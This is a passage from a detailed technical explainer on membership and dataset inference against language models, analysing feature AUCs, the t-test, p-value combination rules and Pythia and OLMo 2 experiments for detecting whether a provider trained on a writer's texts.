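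The DetectGPT results are even harder to interpret. The AUC reaches 0.89 on film subtitles but is 0.00 on both PhilPapers and Project Gutenberg books. An AUC of 0.00 would mean that the feature separates members from non-members perfectly but in the wrong direction, which seems less likely than a failed computation or a tiny sample. Maini and colleagues comment on some of the high values but not on the zeros.

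An arbiter therefore cannot choose one feature in advance, or even decide whether a high value should count for or against membership. This is why dataset inference fits new weights on split A in every dispute.

### Near-chance results on pre-training data

Duan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single features a few months before the dataset-inference paper appeared. They tested the five kinds of feature in the table of Wikipedia results on Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using seven parts of the Pile and the Pile as a whole. They took members from the training split and non-members from the test split, removed further duplicates between the two, and cut each text to at most 200 words.

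On the models trained on the deduplicated Pile, no feature reached an AUC of 0.6 on any part except GitHub. Larger models were slightly more vulnerable, but on the whole Pile the AUC of the loss rose only from 0.503 for the smallest model to 0.513 for the largest. Comparison with a reference model did best overall, with an AUC of 0.558 for the largest model.

GitHub was the exception, with AUCs as high as 0.717. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, found AUCs between 0.47 and 0.50 for all six features on GitHub. The extra removal of duplicates may be one reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues explain that deleting test texts that resemble training texts changes what kind of text remains in the test set. If two copies of a rare document land in the training split, ordinary deduplication keeps one, but if both land in the test split, it keeps both, because it compares test texts only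 with training texts. The two sets then differ in a way unrelated to what the model learned.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations for the weak results. One is that developers train models on an enormous amount of text, typically in only about one pass, so a single text leaves little trace. To test this, they measured AUCs on versions of the Pythia models saved during training, always taking the members from the most recent 100 steps. The AUCs started near chance, rose over the next few thousand steps and then gradually declined as the models saw more data. The decline fits the 2021 theorem for linear classifiers. In models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over a web-text collection, the AUCs rose linearly with the number of passes.

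The paper's other explanation is that the boundary between members and non-members is fuzzy. A text outside the training data can still contain quotations, stock phrases and whole sentences that the model was trained on. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia text also appeared in the training data (the paper gives 39.3% elsewhere). For PubMed Central, which contains full medical papers, the figure was 41.0%.

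When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less with the training data, the features did much better. On PubMed Central, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.512 to 0.792. This is only weak evidence that overlap makes the features fail, because the filter selects non-members that are unusually different from the training data. The filter creates the same kind of artificial gap as the dates in WikiMIA, and Duan and colleagues advise against using it in benchmarks. Overlap also cannot be the main obstacle on GitHub, where it averages 76.9% and the AUCs are the highest.

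Changing a single token can also make a member look like a non-member. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member with a random one and applied a loss threshold that would flag 10% of ordinary non-members. It flagged practically none of the altered members. One misprint could therefore hide a writer's passage from a test of that passage alone, even if the provider trained on every other word of it.

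*CheckMIABench* makes a cleaner comparison by using the order in which a model sees its training data. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models about 95% of the way through their first pass over the Pile, and used texts from before that point as members and texts from after it as non-members. Both groups come from the same source because developers shuffle the data before training. The paper tested six attacks, including the loss, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and the zlib ratio, on five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. All the AUCs fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. The sample mixed all the parts of the Pile, so the result doesn't show whether a feature works on one part, such as GitHub.

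### Attacks with purpose-built reference models

All these results come from methods that need fairly little compute, so either the signal is missing or the features are too crude to detect it. Hayes and colleagues helped to settle this by scaling up LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), which needs much more compute. They trained more than 4,000 models to run it. LiRA estimates what loss to expect on each individual text. The investigator trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half of the models have trained on any given text. If the suspect model's loss on the text is closer to the losses of the models that trained on it than to those of the models that did not, the text is probably a member.

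With 128 reference models and one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across sizes of the model under attack, with no steady trend. The model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, and the model with 1 billion had one of the lowest, at 0.553. In a test on another model, doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The AUC exceeded 0.7 under less typical conditions, such as after ten passes over the same data, when it was 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters.

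Hayes and colleagues also found 287 non-members among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members after a single pass. For many texts, LiRA's classification could change with the random seed that sets the order of the training data. The same passage from the writer's book could look like a member in one training run and a non-member in another, even though the provider had used it in both.

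The strongest recent result uses a reference model almost identical to the suspect model. OLMo 2 is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and its order. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's main training, after replacing 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. They had paired these documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chosen one from each pair for training. The reference was the institute's official model, trained with the same seed and otherwise the same data.

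The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which then saw one document from each pair once. Features without a reference model still did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.519 for the loss and 0.527 for Min-K%. Comparison with the twin model raised the AUC to 0.767. No outside investigator would have such a twin, but a model trained on the same data in a different order did nearly as well, at 0.745. The AUC can therefore exceed 0.7 even for text that a model has seen only once. Using the publicly downloadable version of the model from just before the final stage as the reference gave an AUC of only 0.603.

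Even the twin was of little use for deciding whether a single document was a member. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it identified 3.8% of members. Banaei and colleagues raised this to 8.8% by allowing for the noise in each document's score. Detection was difficult because documents vary so much. Training on a document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, but the standard deviation of that difference was 0.0309. Documents that the model saw early in the final stage had also lost at least 79% of their initial gain by the end.

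A low false-positive rate can also make an accusation seem more reliable than it is. If only 0.2% of the documents in a large collection were members, more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged at the same 1% threshold would be non-members. If half the collection were members, about 21 of every 100 flagged documents would be non-members.

Some texts are much easier to identify. Short StackExchange posts had an AUC of 0.962 with the twin, and with a threshold set for StackExchange alone, the comparison identified 52% of them while flagging 1% of non-members. Training had a similar average effect on these posts and on arXiv papers, but the posts' scores varied less. Repeated texts are also easier to identify. Banaei and colleagues put eight copies of each arXiv paper into the training data and detected 79% of these papers at the same false-positive rate, although they estimated this from only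 about 100 pairs. The same is true of texts used in fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specialised collection. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six fine-tuning datasets for a method that uses a reference model.

The choice of feature remains uncertain even with a better reference model. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Min-K%++ did slightly better than Min-K% without a reference, with an AUC of 0.559 against 0.527. Most of that advantage came from arXiv papers, and the two were nearly equal on StackExchange. But when Banaei and colleagues added each feature to the comparison with the twin, Min-K% raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816, while Min-K%++ lowered it to 0.665.

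A single feature therefore fails to identify an ordinary text that the model saw once during pre-training, and no one feature works for every kind of text. Training still leaves a trace, since the document in the training data gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the OLMo 2 pairs. Banaei and colleagues estimate that pooling just 13 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level, if the investigator had the twin model and equally well-matched unseen documents.

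## The t-test on the second half of the data

The test on split B compares the mean membership score of the suspect texts, μ_sus, with that of the held-out texts, μ_held. Lower scores look more like members, so Maini and colleagues state the hypotheses as follows:

H₀: μ_sus ≥ μ_held

H₁: μ_sus < μ_held

The paper prints ≤ in the second line, which would put equal means under both hypotheses. The alternative is one-sided, so a suspect mean above the held-out mean is no evidence of training, however large the difference.

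The null hypothesis is that the means are equal or the suspect mean is higher. The t-test calculates the p-value assuming equal means, because a false positive is most likely in that case. The null hypothesis is about the scores, and whether a result about them settles what the provider did is a separate dispute.

### The t statistic

The t statistic divides the observed gap between the means by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

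t = (x̄_held − x̄_sus) / √(s²_held / n_held + s²_sus / n_sus)

Here x̄ is the mean score of a set in split B, s is the standard deviation of its scores, and n is the number of texts in the set. The denominator is the standard error of the gap. A large positive t is evidence of training, and with many texts t must exceed about 1.28 for a p-value below 0.1.

Suppose the writer has a hundred printed passages and a hundred drafts. Half of each go into split A, so 50 of each remain for the test. Suppose also that the printed passages have a mean score of 0.48 and the drafts 0.52, both with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the difference is then 0.04, so t is 1.0 and the p-value is about 0.16, too high to reject the null hypothesis. With 1,000 of each in the test and the same means and standard deviations, the standard error falls to 0.0089, t is 4.5 and the p-value is about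 four in a million.

The formula above is Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two sets to have different standard deviations, while Student's version assumes they are equal. Maini and colleagues do not say which version they used, but with equal numbers of texts both give the same t and almost the same p-value. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) specifies Welch's test, with a stricter threshold of 0.01.

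Before the test, Maini and colleagues discard the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of the scores. This prevents a few strange texts from dominating the means, but it also makes the p-values slightly too small. Discarding the extremes reduces the standard deviation, which the t-test uses to estimate the precision of the mean, but it doesn't make the mean more precise. If the scores are normally distributed and the arbiter trims each set separately, t varies about 12.5% more than it should. A test at the 0.1 level then has a false-positive rate of about 12.7%, and a test at the 0.01 level about 1.9%. Yuen's t-test, which is designed for trimmed data, corrects for this.

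### Why the test needs fresh texts

A t-test on split A would be misleading because a regression can separate the texts it was fitted to even if the provider is innocent and every feature is noise. With k independent noise features and many more texts than features, a fully fitted regression produces a t of about √k. For 52 features, t is about 7.2, which gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

Adding texts to split A would not help, because the accidental gaps between the sets and the standard error shrink at the same rate, so t stays near √k. The overlap between the 52 features helps a little, since it gives the regression fewer independent ways to fit noise. But even 20 independent features would give a t of about 4.5 and a p-value of about four in a million. A test on split A would therefore indicate that almost every provider had trained on the data.

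The weights are fixed before the test on split B, without any knowledge of its texts. If the suspect and held-out texts are exchangeable, meaning that swapping texts between the two sets would not change any of the probabilities, then the expected gap between their weighted sums is zero whatever the weights are. Weights fitted to noise therefore make the test less able to detect training, but they do not make a false positive more likely.

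The drawback of this split is that the test uses only half of the texts. Since t grows with the square root of the number of texts, this reduces the expected t by about 30% compared with a test on all of them using weights known in advance. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* describes the same split in a version for diffusion models, with logistic instead of linear regression.

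Testing on fresh texts protects only against chance patterns. If the drafts differ systematically from the printed passages, the regression can learn that difference on split A and detect it again on split B. Zhao and colleagues studied this problem with blog posts.

### How many weak signals make a strong one

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes pooling a weak signal over a whole dataset as a different and much easier statistical problem than deciding whether each individual text was in the training data.

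Assume that the scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both sets, and let δ be the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations. The difference between one random held-out score and one random suspect score has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(δ / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. With n texts on each side, the standard error of the gap between the sample means is √(2/n), so the expected t is approximately δ√(n/2). Substituting for δ gives

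expected t ≈ √n × Φ⁻¹(AUC).

The AUC in this formula is the AUC of the combined membership score on split B. The table shows what the formula gives for three weak scores.

| AUC | Texts on each side | Expected t | p-value at that t | Chance of a p-value below 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.52 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 0.52 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 62% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 49% |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.00004 | 99.6% |
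| 0.60 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.006 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 8.0 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | over 99.9% |

A score with an AUC of 0.55 is nearly useless for judging one passage, but it is close to conclusive with 1,000 passages on each side. At an AUC of 0.52, the test often misses real training even with 1,000 passages on each side, and it needs about 2,600 for a 90% chance of detecting it. An arbiter who used only the loss, with the AUC of 0.513 that Duan and colleagues measured for the largest Pythia model, would need about 6,200 for the same chance.

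The formula can also be used to estimate the AUC from a p-value. Some of the p-values that Maini and colleagues report are around 10⁻³⁰. With 1,000 texts on each side, such a value requires a t of about 11.5. Dividing by √1,000 gives 0.36, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and the mean scores would be half a standard deviation apart. Most single features do far worse than this on the Pile.

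Combining features could raise the AUC. If the features are uncorrelated, the squares of their standardised gaps add up, so nine features with an AUC of 0.55 each could together reach 0.64. However, the 52 features overlap heavily, and few of them reach 0.55. Correlated features can still help if one cancels noise in another, as when a perturbed copy of a text corrects for the text's difficulty. A difference between the two sets unrelated to training would also raise the AUC. The p-value alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

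Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured the effect of pooling directly. They adapted dataset inference to Pythia models, using ten features: perplexity, its lower-case version, the zlib ratio and seven versions of Min-K%. A linear model, fitted to 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, combined the features into one score for each paragraph, where a paragraph is any stretch of text that fits into the model's context window. They then pooled the paragraph scores for whole documents and for collections of documents. These are the AUCs for the model with 6.9 billion parameters:

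| Part of the Pile | One sentence | One paragraph | One document | 500 documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv | 0.501 ± 0.003 | 0.528 ± 0.004 | 0.697 ± 0.060 | 0.943 ± 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.507 ± 0.004 | 0.523 ± 0.013 | 0.560 ± 0.011 | 0.844 ± 0.132 |
| Hacker News | 0.500 ± 0.003 | 0.511 ± 0.015 | 0.513 ± 0.040 | 0.709 ± 0.340 |

These AUCs measure how well the method distinguishes member collections from non-member ones. To rank the collections, Puerto and colleagues used a version of the t statistic that leaves out the number of texts. This does not affect the ranking of collections of equal size, but the result cannot be converted directly into a p-value.

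Under the normal approximation, pooling K independent texts raises the AUC to Φ(√K × Φ⁻¹(AUC)). For 500 texts with the paragraph AUCs in the table, this gives 0.94 for arXiv, 0.73 for Hacker News and 0.90 for Wikipedia, all within the reported margins. The match on arXiv is weaker evidence for the approximation than it looks, because 500 documents could supply thousands of paragraphs. The average arXiv document in the Pile has about 14,000 tokens, enough for seven paragraphs of the maximum length. If all of these paragraphs were independent, the predicted AUC would be above 0.999.

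The margin of ±0.340 for Hacker News shows the risk of pooling a very weak signal. If the regression has learned weights that point in the wrong direction, pooling makes the score more consistently wrong, and the AUC can fall well below 0.5. In a dispute, this would produce a p-value near 1, and the provider would escape detection. Puerto and colleagues could also fit the weights to texts known to be members, whereas an arbiter has only texts that the writer suspects are members.

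### Ten random splits and the combined p-value

The p-value depends partly on how the texts are divided between splits A and B. One random division might give 0.04 and another 0.20. If the arbiter could try several divisions and report the lowest p-value, the false-positive rate would rise. With ten independent tests, an innocent provider would have a 65% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.1.

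Maini and colleagues therefore split the data with ten random seeds, run the whole procedure on each split and combine the ten p-values. Repeated splitting is common in statistics. According to *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021), it makes the result more stable and can often recover some of the power lost by testing on only part of the data. Large applications usually use three to ten repetitions.

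The ten p-values are not independent, because every division uses the same texts. This rules out methods that require independence, such as Fisher's. Maini and colleagues use the formula

p_combined = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀),

which they write in the equivalent form 1 − exp(Σ log(1 − pᵢ)).

To see that this is safe, we need a definition of a valid p-value. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, define it as one that, under the null hypothesis, falls at or below any threshold ε with a probability of at most ε. The proof takes three steps:

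1. Every factor 1 − pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so the product of all ten is no larger than the smallest factor, which is 1 minus the largest p-value.
2. The combined value is therefore at least as large as the largest pᵢ, and so at least as large as p₁.
3. Whenever the combined value is at or below ε, so is p₁. If p₁ is valid, this happens with a probability of at most ε.

The proof holds for any dependence among the p-values, but it assumes that at least one of them, fixed in advance, is valid. The formula therefore cannot correct an error that affects all ten tests.

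The formula is much stricter than it needs to be. If all ten p-values are equal, each must be about 0.0105 for the combined value to reach 0.1. This requires a t of 2.31 instead of 1.28, which takes about three times as many texts. Ten p-values of 0.5, a typical result for an innocent provider, combine to 0.999. Combined values close to 1 are therefore expected when the provider did not train on the texts, and they do not show that the individual tests strongly favoured the provider. The lowest value that Maini and colleagues report for such a case in their main results is 0.58. Ten p-values of 0.083 would give the same value, although each is below the threshold.

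We can also bound the real false-positive rate. The combined value can be 0.1 or less only if the average of the ten p-values is at most 0.0105. Vovk and Wang cite an older result by Rüschendorf that twice the average of valid p-values is a valid p-value, however the p-values depend on each other. So if the individual p-values are valid, the nominal threshold of 0.1 gives a false-positive rate of at most 2.1%. This leaves some room for small errors such as the one from trimming.

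Several other rules are valid under any dependence, and most are less demanding. Suppose nine of the divisions give a p-value of 0.001 and the tenth gives 0.2:

| Rule | Combined p-value |
|---|---:|
| Formula of Maini and colleagues | 0.207 |
| Largest p-value | 0.200 |
| Twice the average | 0.042 |
| Ten times the smallest (Bonferroni) | 0.010 |
| Twice the median | 0.002 |

One unlucky division prevents a finding under the first two rules, while the other three rules still reject the null hypothesis at 0.1. The arbiter must choose the rule before seeing the results, because picking the most favourable one afterwards would undo the protection.

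The largest p-value is always at least as good a choice as the formula, because it is equally safe and never higher. The formula also cannot recover the power lost by splitting, because the combined value is never below the p-value from the first division. An arbiter who stopped after one division would therefore reject the null hypothesis at least as often. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) notes a milder, general form of this problem, in which rules designed for the worst possible dependence are conservative and sometimes do worse than a single split.

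Twice the average p-value is a natural alternative. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) describes it as rejecting the null hypothesis at level α when the average p-value is at most α/2. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the factor of 2 cannot be improved as long as the rule treats all the p-values symmetrically. This holds even though p-values from repeated random splits are exchangeable, which excludes many forms of dependence.

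The published version of the 2024 paper attributes the formula to Šidák. The usual Šidák correction is a different calculation:

p_Šidák = 1 − (1 − p_min)¹⁰,

where p_min is the smallest of the ten. For ten independent tests, this is the probability that at least one p-value would be as small as p_min by chance. It agrees with the formula of Maini and colleagues only when all ten p-values are equal. If one p-value is 0.001 and nine are 0.5, the Šidák correction gives 0.010, and their formula gives 0.998. A single striking result is enough for Šidák, whereas their formula needs all ten p-values to be small. The preprint from June 2024 contains the same formula but calls it an approximation and does not mention Šidák. The mislabelling does not endanger an innocent provider, because the formula they printed is the stricter of the two. It would matter if someone read only the name and implemented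 the usual correction instead.

The 2021 method for image classifiers combined its p-values differently. Maini and colleagues repeated each test 100 times on randomly drawn data and took the harmonic mean of the p-values, which gives most weight to the smallest. Vovk and Wang calculated that the harmonic mean of 100 p-values must be multiplied by about 7.5 to be valid under every form of dependence. Without such a correction, this rule can be too lenient, unlike the newer rule for language models, which is too strict.

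### Excerpts from the same document

The standard error in the t statistic assumes that the texts are independent. Excerpts from the same document usually are not. They share a subject, style and vocabulary, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Twenty excerpts from one essay therefore contain less information than one excerpt from each of twenty essays.

Suppose each document supplies m excerpts, and the scores of any two excerpts from the same document have a correlation of r. The variance of the mean score is then larger than the usual formula assumes by a factor of

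1 + (m − 1)r,

which statisticians call the design effect. The real standard error is the usual one multiplied by the square root of this factor, and the effective number of texts is the actual number divided by it.

Suppose each side has 1,000 excerpts, 20 from each of 50 documents, and excerpts from the same document have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the 1,000 excerpts carry about as much information as 345 independent texts. If the arbiter ignores this, the standard deviation of t will be 1.7 times what the test assumes. A test at the 0.1 level will have a false-positive rate of about 23%, and a test at the 0.01 level will have a rate of about 8.6%. The correlation also weakens genuine evidence. With an AUC of 0.55, the expected t is 2.3 after the correction, compared with 4.0 for 1,000 independent texts.

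Taking more excerpts from the same documents soon stops helping, because each document counts as at most 1/r independent texts (ten in this example), however large m is. Repeating the random division does not help either, since the same documents appear in all ten tests and make every p-value too small.

A second problem arises if excerpts from one document land in both splits. Suppose one of the suspect essays is about chemistry and none of the held-out essays are. The regression on split A may learn to give low scores to chemical terms, and the rest of that essay will then get low scores on split B. Split B then no longer provides the fresh texts that the argument for splitting requires. The arbiter can avoid this by assigning each document entirely to one split.

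The simplest remedy for the correlation is to average the scores within each document and run the t-test on the averages, with the number of documents as n. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) similarly averages scores for short sequences into one score per document, but to calculate AUCs. With only a few units on each side, a rank-based test such as the Mann–Whitney U test may be safer than a t-test. Puerto and colleagues use that test when they have fewer than 30 paragraph scores and the scores are not normally distributed.

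For the writer with a single book, averaging by document would leave one number on each side, too few to run a test. She could use chapters as the units instead, though chapters of one book may still be correlated. Because she has a printed version and a draft of each chapter, the arbiter can subtract one mean score from the other, chapter by chapter, and test whether the average difference is above zero. A chapter that is hard to predict in print is probably hard to predict in draft as well, and the subtraction removes much of that shared difficulty.

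## Results on models whose training data is known

Researchers need a model with public training data to check whether dataset inference gives the right answer. Maini and colleagues used the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile's training split. The test should therefore detect training on a suspect set from the training split, but not on one from the validation split.

### The main experiment

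Maini and colleagues tested models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. They used 20 of the Pile's 22 parts, leaving out the Enron emails and the NIH grant abstracts, and treated each part as a separate dispute. The suspect texts came from the training split and the held-out texts from the validation split. They ran the t-test on 1,000 texts from each set and trained the regression on other texts.

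The account pratyushmaini on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts data from the project. For most parts of the Pile, it provides 2,000 training texts and 2,000 validation texts, enough to put 1,000 of each in split A and 1,000 of each in split B. The texts average roughly 2,000 bytes, or about 300 words, so those from the Pile's book collections are short passages.

For the model with 12 billion parameters, the combined p-value was below 0.001 on 19 of the 20 parts and 0.01 on the other, PubMed Central. The test therefore gave the right answer on all 20 at the threshold of 0.1.

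A combined p-value below 0.001 requires all ten individual p-values to be below 0.001, so t must exceed 3.09 on every division of the data. With 1,000 texts on each side, a t of 3.09 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54. The combined score reached this level even on GitHub, where the six features that Maini and colleagues highlight do no better than guessing.

### Comparing validation texts with each other

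To check for false positives, Maini and colleagues split the validation texts from each part into two sets of 500 and used one as the suspect set. Pythia had trained on neither set, so any positive result would have been false. The combined p-value was 0.58 on arXiv, 0.98 on OpenWebText2 and on the patent texts (USPTO), and 1.00 on the other 17 parts. Values near 1 are normal for the rule that combines the ten p-values.

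Twenty correct results are reassuring, but they are consistent with a wide range of false-positive rates. A procedure with a 14% false-positive rate would have about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent tests.

The comparison also used half as many texts as the main experiment, which made it less sensitive. With 500 texts on each side, a difference between the sets typically has to reach an AUC of about 0.54 to produce a combined p-value of 0.1, compared with about 0.53 with 1,000 texts. The comparison could therefore miss a small difference that would cause a false positive in a full-sized test.

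More seriously, both sets came from the validation split, so the check cannot detect differences between training and validation texts that are unrelated to training. Removing duplicates can create such a difference, as Wang and colleagues explain, and so can the small number of documents in some parts of the Pile. Puerto and colleagues report that nine parts, including Books3, Project Gutenberg and PhilPapers, have fewer than 3,000 documents in the validation and test splits. If about half of those documents are in the validation split, then 2,000 validation passages from one of these parts must include more than one passage from some documents.

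The regression could learn the subjects and style of particular books on split A and recognise the same books on split B. The main experiment would then show a difference even if training had no detectable effect. Comparing validation passages with each other would not reveal this problem if Maini and colleagues divided them at random, because both groups would contain passages from the same books.

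In the released files, the two splits seem to differ in some parts. Measured in bytes, the training texts are on average 16% longer than the validation texts for Ubuntu, and 11% longer for PhilPapers and for YouTube subtitles. The gap is below 3% for the 15 other parts in both the release and the experiment. Training cannot change a text's length, so these gaps have some other cause, perhaps a few documents that supplied many passages. Ubuntu and PhilPapers also have some of the most extreme AUCs for single features. But the release may not match the experiment exactly, since it includes the Enron emails and the NIH abstracts in place of the two PubMed parts.

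### The missing control

A better check would be to run the same test, on the same training and validation texts, with a model that had never trained on the Pile. If the p-values stayed low, differences between the texts would have to be the cause. If they rose to the level of the validation check, Pythia's training would be the best explanation for the original result. Maini and colleagues do not report this control.

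The control model could have some familiarity with the texts. A model trained on another copy of Wikipedia may have seen both the Pile's training articles and its validation articles, but this would do little harm as long as it saw both sets equally often.

Maini and colleagues already had some of the necessary measurements because they had computed the losses of their four reference models on both sets. They could have treated one of these models as the suspect model. A negative result from TinyStories would be weak evidence, though, because differences in style or subject that affect Pythia's losses may not affect those of such a small model. A model similar to Pythia in size and ability would be a more convincing control.

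In the closest published result, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of one blogger's posts and found that the test also identified posts they had left out as training data. Ordinary differences between documents can therefore cause false positives, but the experiment does not show how often this happened on the Pile.

Other papers build related controls into their methods. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the suspect model with reference models known not to have been trained on the disputed data, and with copies of those models fine-tuned on it. For six parts of the Pile, *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) trains a classifier on word counts, without using the language model, to estimate how likely each text is to be a member. It fits the classifier on 80% of the data and evaluates Pythia-12B's perplexity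 on the remaining 20%, which allows a correction for differences visible in the words alone.

A word-count classifier can miss differences in grammar, layout or word order. Jiang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* that the simple checks in earlier work cannot detect some of the shifts behind faulty evaluations. They provide statistically checked member and non-member sets for Pythia and two other models. A control model would complement such checks because it would process the texts in the same way as the suspect model.

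### Sample size, model size and repeated texts

Maini and colleagues also varied the number of texts from about ten to 1,000. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough for a p-value below 0.1, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. A writer with a hundred passages might have enough evidence if her book behaved like one of the easier parts, but she could not know in advance whether it would. She would also need separate passages for split A.

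With larger models, more of the p-values fell below 0.1. The improvement was mainly on the most difficult parts, since the median p-value across the parts and the p-value for Wikipedia both changed little with model size. Maini and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger models' tendency to memorise more of their training data.

Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on the original Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicate documents removed. With 500 texts, the test gave low p-values more consistently for the models trained on the original Pile. Maini and colleagues suggest that repeated texts leave a stronger membership signal. This is plausible, but duplicates can also weaken the test. The original Pile can contain copies of the same document in both the training and validation splits, so a model may have trained on some of the texts that the test treats as non-members.

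### Preprocessing and false positives

The results also depend on how the tester treats outliers. Maini and colleagues compared three approaches: replacing outliers with the mean, removing them, and doing both. They tried each with and without normalising the features to a common scale, giving six versions of the test. All six detected real training on every part of the Pile, but three produced false positives when comparing validation texts.

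| Treatment of outliers | Normalised | Highest p-value for real training | False positives on validation texts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Replaced and removed | No | 0.02 | Books3 (0.05), USPTO (0.05) |
| Replaced and removed | Yes | below 0.01 | Books3 (0.04) |
| Replaced | No | 0.02 | None |
| Replaced | Yes | 0.05 | USPTO (0.03) |
| Removed | No | 0.03 | None |
| Removed | Yes | 0.01 | None |

Four false positives in 120 comparisons is not a high rate, but all four come from two parts of the Pile. One of those parts is Books3, a collection of books and so one of the closest to the writer's case. On the same Books3 texts, both versions that only remove outliers gave a combined p-value of 1.00. Changing how a few extreme values are treated can therefore change the result from no evidence of training to a false positive against a provider that did not train on the texts.

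Maini and colleagues chose the version in the last row. They argue that the other approaches distort the scores, citing the false positives as evidence. The validation check is not an independent test of the chosen version, because its results helped to justify the choice. A stronger check would apply the fixed procedure to texts that played no part in choosing it.

The paper is also unclear about which version a new user should run. Its charts label the proposed method as removal with normalisation. But its instructions are to normalise the features, replace their outliers with the mean before fitting the regression, and remove outlying scores before the t-test. These steps seem closer to the second row of the table, the version with a false positive on Books3. An arbiter would have to choose a version before testing, ideally by checking the published code.

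### Pooling paragraphs and documents

The Pythia experiment produces one result for each part of the Pile, so it does not measure how reliably the test separates many member collections from many non-member ones. Puerto and colleagues measured this on 13 parts. They excluded the nine with few held-out documents. Leaving those out also reduces the risk that a few long books dominate the results.

Even the remaining parts had too few documents to form many non-overlapping collections. ArXiv had about 4,800 non-member documents, enough for only 48 collections of 100. Puerto and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the members and 1,000 from the non-members, each containing 10 to 500 documents.

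They report the following AUCs for two Pythia models. The first three columns of results are for the model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the last is for the model with 2.8 billion.

| Part of the Pile | One paragraph | One document | 500 documents | 500 documents, smaller model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv | 0.557 | 0.697 | 0.943 | 0.718 |
| Wikipedia | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.850 | 0.665 |
| Hacker News | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.709 | 0.686 |
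| OpenWebText2 | 0.513 | 0.519 | 0.615 | 0.544 |
| USPTO | 0.520 | 0.534 | 0.609 | 0.512 |
| FreeLaw | 0.526 | 0.538 | 0.551 | 0.511 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.550 | 0.520 |
| GitHub | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.497 | 0.479 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, where the paragraph AUCs for arXiv and Wikipedia are about 0.03 higher than in the main results, possibly because the paragraph length differs. The appendix also lists single-sentence AUCs of 0.865 on GitHub and 0.931 on Pile-CC for the larger model. Those two values are hard to believe, since whole paragraphs from the same parts scored no better than guessing and, according to the paper's discussion, no sentence-level test succeeded.

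Pooling clearly worked on arXiv with the larger model and probably worked on Wikipedia, where the margin was ±0.144. The other results are less certain because the collections overlap. All 1,000 member collections come from the same pool of documents, so any chance difference between the member and non-member pools affects every comparison. With 4,000 documents in each pool and 500 in each collection, a chance difference of typical size would move the AUC from 0.5 to about 0.36 or 0.64. The AUCs for USPTO (0.609) and OpenWebText2 (0.615) are within that range.

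Puerto and colleagues identify two conditions for success:

- The paragraph scores must contain some signal. As a rule of thumb, their AUC should be above 0.51.
- There must be enough paragraphs to pool. Documents with only three paragraphs of 2,048 tokens were too short for a reliable verdict on one document, even when the paragraph AUC was high enough.

Small increases in the AUC for single paragraphs greatly increased the AUC for whole collections. A paragraph AUC of 0.51 led to collection AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, while 0.53 led to collection AUCs between 0.6 and 0.9. For 500 independent paragraphs, the normal approximation predicts collection AUCs of 0.71 and 0.95, respectively. The observed AUCs are lower, perhaps because paragraphs from the same document are correlated or because the learned weights transferred imperfectly to new texts.

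The results on GitHub are difficult to reconcile with the Pythia experiment. Maini and colleagues' p-value there implies a score with an AUC of about 0.54 or more, which should give an AUC of about 0.99 for collections of 500 texts. Puerto and colleagues found 0.497. They used a smaller model and ten features, omitting the reference models and most of the perturbations. Maini and colleagues' additional features may have detected traces of training that the ten missed, or some other difference between the training and validation texts. Running both sets of features on a control model would help distinguish these explanations.

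### Models with further training

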